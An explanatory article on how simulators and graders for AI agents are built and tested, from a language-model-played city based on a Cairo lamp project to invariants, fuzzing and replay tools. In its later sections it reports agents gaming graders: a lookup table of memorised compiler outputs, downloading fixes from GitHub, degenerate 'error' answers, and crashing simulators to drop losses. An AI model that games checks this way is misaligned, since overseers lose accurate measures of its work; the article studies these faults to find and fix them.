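The simulated city of Memphis is unusually well documented because its designers had a real event to copy. In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat for five afternoon shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible out of parts from local shops, and it made two.

The shops caused some of the trouble, because in 12 of 19 first requests they lacked the right item or had too few. But Ahmed and Khalil mostly blame the model's decisions. It bought one folding stand from a shop that had five, and never got the others. It later spent 865 pounds on rides to send six sets of parts to a technician across the city, even though the technician who had wired the first lamp worked next door to the parts shop.

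They then tried to turn the first two shifts into a test that other agents could repeat. Their first simulator was mostly ordinary code. It kept track of the city, allowed the workers a fixed set of actions, and used language models only to interpret the agent's messages and write the workers' replies. Every round of checking turned up another situation the rules didn't cover, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop. Each repair added a special case, and some broke other things. In a later version with less code, the agent scored zero in the first four completed trials.

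Ahmed and Khalil gave up on this approach and had GPT-6.1 Sol simulate the workers, shops and traffic. Code still handles the clock, the budget and other things a language model does badly. After the change, most problems came from missing facts or loose wording, which they could fix in one place.

But the new simulator had faults a coded one wouldn't have. In one early trial, the simulated workers couldn't find the delivery address and 14 finished lamps never arrived, while in another they found it easily. The simulator also made success too easy. When an agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes, a design it had never tested, every lamp worked.

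Three additions brought the model under control. A facts file, written before each trial, lists what the real workers had seen at 23 businesses. For things they hadn't seen, such as other shops' stock, the file contains values drawn at random from plausible ranges, with a new draw for each of five versions of the city. The model must also produce problems as often as they occurred in the real project. Finally, a separate program decides at random when a worker makes a mistake, because the language model produced only trivial mistakes on its own.

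In the final version, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial. With a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 lamps without the advice and 4.6 with it.

Ahmed and Khalil never tested whether the coded or the model-played version was closer to the real city, so their preference is based on how hard each was to repair. The main weakness they saw in the agent does not seem to depend on which version is used. In 14 of 16 audited trials in the coded version, GPT-6.1 Sol failed because it improvised lamp stands instead of buying them, and it often did the same in the model-played version.

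### Bias, estimation and coverage

Ahmed and Khalil split the simulator's one-step error, the ε in the simulation lemma, into two parts by comparing both Cairo and the simulation with an imagined third city, the one the model would produce if it followed the facts file and the setback rates perfectly. The total error is at most the distance from Cairo to this imagined city plus the distance from the imagined city to what the model actually produces.

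| Error | Meaning | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model departs from the facts it was given | A technician refuses work that the file says he can take | Clearer instructions or a better model |
| Estimation | The facts are imprecise about things the workers observed | Technicians were late in 3 of 5 cases, so the true rate is uncertain | More observations of the same things |
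| Coverage | The facts are guesses about things nobody observed | The stock of a shop that no worker visited | Seeing more of the city |

Estimation error falls slowly as cases are added. With 3 late technicians out of 5, the true rate could plausibly be between 27 and 85 per cent. Narrowing this to within 10 points either way would take about 65 cases, or 13 more projects like the one in Cairo.

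None of their checks measures coverage error directly, but they searched the model's logs for business names as a rough guide. Of the entries that named any business, 75 per cent in trials with the advice and 67 per cent in trials without it included only names from the 23 known ones. These figures are too favourable, because the model also guessed some details about the known businesses.

To look for bias, they had a separate copy of Opus audit every trial. It read all the simulating model's inputs and outputs, listed each departure from the facts file and estimated the chance that each one had changed the number of lamps. The auditor rated seven of the ten trials in the final round fair and two mostly fair. In the other trial, a simulated technician had refused three times to commit to another batch, although the file gave him the capacity. The auditor estimated a chance of about 45 per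 cent that this had reduced the number of lamps.

The audits are sometimes wrong too. A human reviewer checked four of them and agreed with three of the verdicts and 13 of the 19 errors listed. Passing also involved some luck. Ahmed and Khalil revised the simulator until a round of ten trials met three conditions, then stopped. When they ran three more rounds on the unchanged simulator with Opus as the agent, one would have failed.

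### The punctual technicians

An audit that compares a trial with the facts file can't find a mistake in the file. In Cairo, technicians and shops had missed three of five promised times, and Ahmed and Khalil meant every simulated technician to be late equally often. But the file mistakenly allowed only one technician, the one across the city, to be late. The technicians who did the wiring in the final round kept all 20 of their promises, and because this matched the file, an audit would have found no error.

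Ahmed and Khalil found the fault with a different method. They had separate copies of Opus count how often each kind of setback occurred in the simulation, then compared the rates with those from the real project. Six of the eight rates were compatible. However, long car rides in the simulation were late all 44 times, against 4 times out of 6 in Cairo, and first requests to shops failed 83 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. The overall rate of technicians' missed promises was among the six compatible rates, but a closer look showed that all the simulated misses came from a parts shop that kept withdrawing its offer to do the wiring.

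This counts as an estimation error in the three-way division, but more observations would not have helped, because the researchers already had the right rate and had left it out of most entries. They estimate that the mistake added only about 0.04 lamps to each trial with the advice, because the agents had ordered the wiring days in advance. If delays on the day of collection lasted about two hours, the figure would be between 1.2 and 2.3 lamps.

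Even if the file were correct, the scores might not mean anything outside the simulation. Ahmed and Khalil say they cannot show that an agent's score in Memphis predicts its success at managing real people. They have only one real attempt for comparison, and it had produced no lamps after two shifts. GPT-6.1 Sol also delivered none in three of its five final trials without the advice. But the agent in the real attempt used more reasoning effort, and it had less reason to hurry because three shifts remained.

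The agents' familiar mistakes are also weak evidence. Stands are scarce in the simulated city because they were scarce for the real workers, so any agent that buys too few will run into the same obstacle. In addition, GPT-6.1 Sol simulates the city, grades the lamps and is the main agent being tested. Without the advice, Opus got similar results, which makes a large effect from this overlap less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

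## How can simulator errors be found and bounded?

Counting delays across many trials showed that the technicians in Memphis were too punctual, which audits of individual trials could not have shown. Any single check detects only some kinds of error, as even a very small simulator can show.

### A delivery simulator with an uncleared queue

In this made-up example, a courier works eight-hour shifts and carries one parcel at a time. A new order arrives every 20 minutes, with the last arriving just as the shift ends. Each delivery takes 15 minutes, including the drive back. Each customer pays £3, fuel costs 50p a trip, and the score is the shift's profit.

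An invariant is a statement that should hold at every step, whatever the agent does. This simulator has at least four:

- The orders received this shift equal those waiting, being carried and delivered.
- The profit equals £3 for every delivery minus 50p for every trip.
- The clock never runs backwards.
- The courier never carries more than one parcel.

Suppose the code that starts a new shift resets the clock, the profit and the order counts but doesn't clear the queue. Undelivered orders then carry over to the next shift. Developers do make this kind of mistake. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) sorted real reinforcement-learning faults from GitHub and Stack Exchange and found five cases in which a program failed to reset or close its environment.

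A greedy courier, who always takes the oldest order immediately, delivers 23 parcels in a correct shift and earns £57.50. An idle courier delivers nothing and leaves 24 orders behind. If the greedy courier works the shift after the idle courier's, a parcel is always ready, so the greedy courier delivers 32 and earns £80.

| Test | Result with the uncleared queue |
|---|---|
| Compare the profit with the number of deliveries | Passes, because old orders pay the normal fee |
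| Check the order totals | Fails as the second shift starts, with 24 orders waiting and none received |
| Run the greedy courier once in a newly started program | Passes, with 23 deliveries |
| Run the greedy courier several times in a row | Gives 23 deliveries, then 24 in every later shift, which is easy to overlook |
| Run the idle courier, then the greedy one | Fails, with 32 deliveries instead of 23 |

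The second test catches the fault because it compares totals. A test that only checked whether each step changed the queue by the right amount would pass, since nothing goes wrong within a shift. Restarting the program before every test would also hide the fault, but a training run with thousands of consecutive shifts would trigger it constantly.

### Results that break a known rule

Physics provides invariants, such as conservation of momentum and energy, but they hold only under certain conditions. Two lumps of clay that collide and stick together lose kinetic energy, so a check that kinetic energy is conserved would report a fault in a correct simulation. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), which tests physics simulations written by language models, applies each check only to scenes where the relevant law holds and allows a 5 per cent error. Claude 3.5's programs passed 37.5 per cent of the momentum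 checks.

A test with a fixed tolerance can miss an error that grows slowly. When the explicit Euler method simulates a frictionless spring in steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by about 1 per cent a second if the spring's angular frequency, ω, is 1 radian per second. If the test allows a 5 per cent error in energy, the simulator would pass a four-second test but fail a six-second one. At ω = 10, it would fail at the fifth step. Testers should therefore check the fastest motion an agent could produce.

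A known-answer test compares the program's output with a result worked out another way, such as the greedy courier's 23 deliveries. It can also check the software around a simulator. *EnvOS* (2026) planted faulty records in evaluations of computer-using agents and set the correct verdict for each beforehand. When a record came from the wrong model, only two of the six checking methods rejected it.

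Even if nobody knows the right output for a given input, people may know how the output should change when the input changes. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. In *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, shifting and rotating a robot's entire mission must shift and rotate its path in the same way. In the delivery simulator, raising the fee from £3 to £4 should raise the greedy courier's profit by exactly £1 per delivery. If it doesn't, at least one of the two profits is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

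### Free points and impossible tasks

A scripted policy follows a fixed rule, so its score is easy to predict. The idle courier should earn nothing, and if it earns anything, the scoring is faulty. A deliberately bad courier who makes 32 empty trips should lose £16, and a random courier should score between the bad courier and the greedy one.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes many such faults in the 147 environments the team used to train a language model. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input got 75 per cent of the best honest interpreter's score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended on exactly that score. The team now looks for clusters of identical scores, because they often come from runs that give the same answer to every input.

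Another environment asked for software that could distinguish valid from invalid cryptographic data. Its grader multiplied the success rate on valid cases by the success rate on invalid ones. Always answering "valid" earned 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but flipping a coin earned ½ × ½, or a quarter of the marks. One of the team's remedies for such faults is Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

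Always answering "valid" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. Only a program that can tell the cases apart scores above zero on average.

Scripted policies of this kind can't show whether a task is possible, so testers also run a reference solution, a known correct answer that the grader should accept. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, use reference solutions to find tasks that have stopped working since release, for example because a website or software package changed. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 43 per cent of those had this problem. Cheaper language models auditing the tasks often disagreed about which ones had stopped working, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions.

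If the reference solution passes, the grader accepts at least one solution, but it may still reject other correct ones. The Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified would pass this check because its reference solution uses the unstated function name that the tests require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit that ran the reference fix and an empty fix on each task and removed tasks whose reference failed. A separate search for tests that reject correct work removed another 471 tasks. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) also checks that its graders can distinguish a valid solution from incomplete, malformed and untouched work.

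### Replaying a single failure

Exact replay can show whether a particular failure came from the agent or the simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, used it on a task where a robot places a can in a basket. In one run, the LingBot-VA policy put the can in the basket and let go. The can then shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

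The team's tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and can reproduce a run bit for bit. It always replays from the beginning, because PhysX, the physics engine, can't exactly restore a saved state once objects touch. If the tester changes one setting and the replay differs from the recording, the change caused the difference.

When the team limited how fast PhysX could push overlapping objects apart, 18 of 21 failed runs succeeded. That alone is weak evidence, because 14 of the 21 also succeeded when the can was ten times heavier. But the heavier can flew off at a typical peak speed of 3.7 metres per second, compared with 1.4 under the limit.

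Other checks also suggested that the engine was at fault. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. With no robot present, the can was thrown out from 91 per cent of 300 starting positions in PhysX and 5 per cent in MuJoCo. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a cut-off in PhysX's collision code. The code treated small triangles in the basket's thin wall as having no area, and then reported an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that weren't touching. With a smaller cut-off, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on five container tasks, compared with 89 before.

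Someone still has to decide which runs to replay. SimuGuard flags sudden movements that neither gravity nor the robot explains, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags that people checked marked real errors.

### Two implementations of the same rules

Comparing independently written implementations can reveal mistakes that no invariant covers. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had coding agents write faster versions of five environments and compared each with a reference version. They tested single components, then combinations, then whole runs with the same seeds and actions. Finally, they trained policies in each version and tested them in both.

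The component tests were essential for HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot. When the coding agent had only whole-run comparisons, it failed to correct the physics in 42 attempts because it couldn't tell which part had caused the divergence. Component tests, including one that checked whether the matrix describing the robot's masses was symmetric, quickly exposed errors such as a force with the wrong sign. The agent then needed only five attempts to correct the physics.

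Karten and colleagues' published averages for HalfCheetah don't support their conclusion that all five pairs are equivalent. The researchers allowed a difference of up to 100 points, but policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points in that version and 1,133 in the reference, a difference of 107.

Comparing two implementations of a simulator can't reveal an error they share, such as a bug copied when one was accurately translated from the other, or an ambiguous rule that both programmers misread in the same way. Two physics engines can also give different results without a bug in either, because they use different models of materials and different methods of stepping through time.

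### Fuzzing a physics engine

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, fuzzing doesn't require an explicit specification of correct behaviour. A tester looking for crashes only needs to see whether the program stops. But a faulty physics engine usually keeps running and returns a wrong position, so the tester needs some way to recognise that the position is wrong.

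Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, solved this by using the fact that, in systems without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state if the outside forces are the same. Friction would break this rule, because a slow block that starts nearby and a fast one that starts further away can come to rest in the same place.

Their tool, PhyFu, tests engines that also calculate gradients, which describe how the final state would change if the starting state changed slightly. Each test has four steps:

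1. Run the engine from a valid starting state and record the final state.
2. Change the starting state slightly and run the engine again.
3. Use the engine's gradients to adjust the changed starting state, bringing the two final states closer together.
4. Compare the two starting states and the two final states.

If the final states match but the starting states don't, the simulation is wrong. If the final states still differ after many adjustments, the gradients are probably wrong.

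Xiao and colleagues tested Google's Brax, Nvidia's Warp, Taichi and Nimble, each in two scenes with 10,000 inputs per scene. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4 per cent) failed the test. One bug can affect thousands of inputs, so this is not a count of bugs. The team traced seven bugs with help from the engines' developers, who had fixed two by the time the paper was written. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each push twice.

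Some of the 5,932 failures may be false alarms. The team chose by hand how close two states had to be to count as the same, and 341 of the inputs showed no clear pattern of error. The two highest counts came from scenes where balls bounced off walls and each other. Colliding balls are a standard example of chaos, and in a chaotic scene even correct gradients may fail to bring the final states together.

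*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) studies how to detect failures from a program's behaviour while it runs. Testers have also begun to fuzz graders. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately careless graders, paired each with a stricter one and gave both the same altered answers. The careless mathematics grader, which took the first number it found as the answer, accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83 per cent). Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Developers can examine each case that only the careless grader accepts to find a specific fault to fix.

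### Using an optimiser as the tester

Optimisers can reach faults that random inputs would rarely trigger. The evolutionary searches that Lehman and colleagues classify as "unintended debugging" found such faults by accident. In search-based software testing, testers define a score that rises as the program comes closer to breaking a requirement, then search for inputs that raise it. RVFuzzer, a tool covered in the robotics survey, similarly varies the control settings of robotic vehicles and uses signs of instability to choose what to try next.

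Ordinary training can also test the simulator if someone inspects the results. Zarov and colleagues examined records of their agents' attempts every one to three days and made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories during the training run. They first found many types of fault in these records rather than by reviewing code.

One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. To catch agents that memorised answers, the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in its test programs. One agent stored the correct outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing, and the table worked for all 518 altered programs. Its entry scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. When the team also changed details such as the notation for constants, the table failed 98.6 per cent of the time.

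Agents often found another exploit after one was closed, as in BenchJack's rounds of repair. After Zarov and colleagues removed future commits from one set of coding tasks, agents downloaded the fix or the project's code from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Testers can look for such exploits before training starts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which AI agents attacked, repaired and solved 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 exploitable.

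Training for points still misses errors that don't raise the agent's score. Suppose the delivery simulator loses any parcel that has waited more than two hours. The greedy courier would never trigger this fault, and other couriers would learn to avoid it. Checking the order totals would reveal it as soon as a slow courier lost a parcel. A search rewarded for breaking invariants would also find it, but such a search can only test invariants that someone has written down.

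### What a clean test supports

Suppose 10,000 independent runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The failure rate is therefore below about 0.03 per cent, or one run in 3,300, with 95 per cent confidence. For *n* clean runs, where *n* is large, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Ten clean runs, the number in one round of the Memphis audits, would show only that the rate is below 26 per cent.

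The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a deterministic simulator runs 100 starting positions 100 times each, they count as only 100 runs, and the bound is about 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the check recognises every failure. If the check catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent. In one of Ray's tests, a standard validation program seemed to perform perfectly because it accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it hadn't been able to read any of them.

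Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the runs sampled. A situation that occurs in one run in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a test of 10,000 runs, but a trained policy might reach it in every run. Training made the warehouse robot push the shelf corner 20 times as often. Allowing for a shift of up to that size would raise the bound to 0.6 per cent, but usually nobody knows how large the shift will be. Karten and colleagues suggest repeating their comparison as policies improve, since stronger policies reach states that weaker ones never visit.

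### What researchers should report

Readers need enough information to judge whether a simulator error could have changed the result. For the delivery simulator, a report might include these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and limits | Simulator 1.1, with its library versions, type of processor and time limit |
| Known faults | Version 1.0 did not clear the queue, so its profits may be too high |
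| Excluded runs | 12 of 1,000 runs crashed; average profit with and without them |
| Second simulator | The same courier's average profit in an independently written version |

An agent's score can depend considerably on the version of the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repairing it and report gains of more than ten percentage points. A line fitted to all the results implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that scored 60 per cent before the repair. Some agents' ranks changed by as many as three places, though the overall order changed little. Time limits can also affect scores. GPT-5.4's scores under two harnesses differed by 20 points, and a longer time limit eliminated the difference.

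Excluding runs can change the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues flagged 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 runs on the five container tasks because an object moved in a way that neither gravity nor contact with the robot could explain. The table compares ways of counting the flagged runs for LingBot-VA and another policy, HyVLA.

| Treatment of flagged runs | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as recorded | 83.1% | 90.0% |
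| Replay them with the ejection slowed down | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclude them | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Count them all as failures, then all as successes | 75.8–98.5% | 86.0–96.0% |

HyVLA leads if the flagged runs count as recorded, and LingBot-VA leads if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that they were no harder than the others. It can also reward bad behaviour, because an agent that can crash the simulator when losing would raise its average if researchers dropped crashed runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the number of affected runs and the success rate without them, and repairing the engine if the fault is frequent.

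Running the same policies in a second simulator can show whether a ranking depends on the first one's faults. Zhou and colleagues compared five policies in the original PhysX engine and in a repaired version. The original ranked HyVLA first, while the repaired version ranked all five in the same order as tests on a real robot. In the repaired version, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs and HyVLA in 94, but after 200 more runs HyVLA had succeeded in 290 of 300, so the two performed about equally well.
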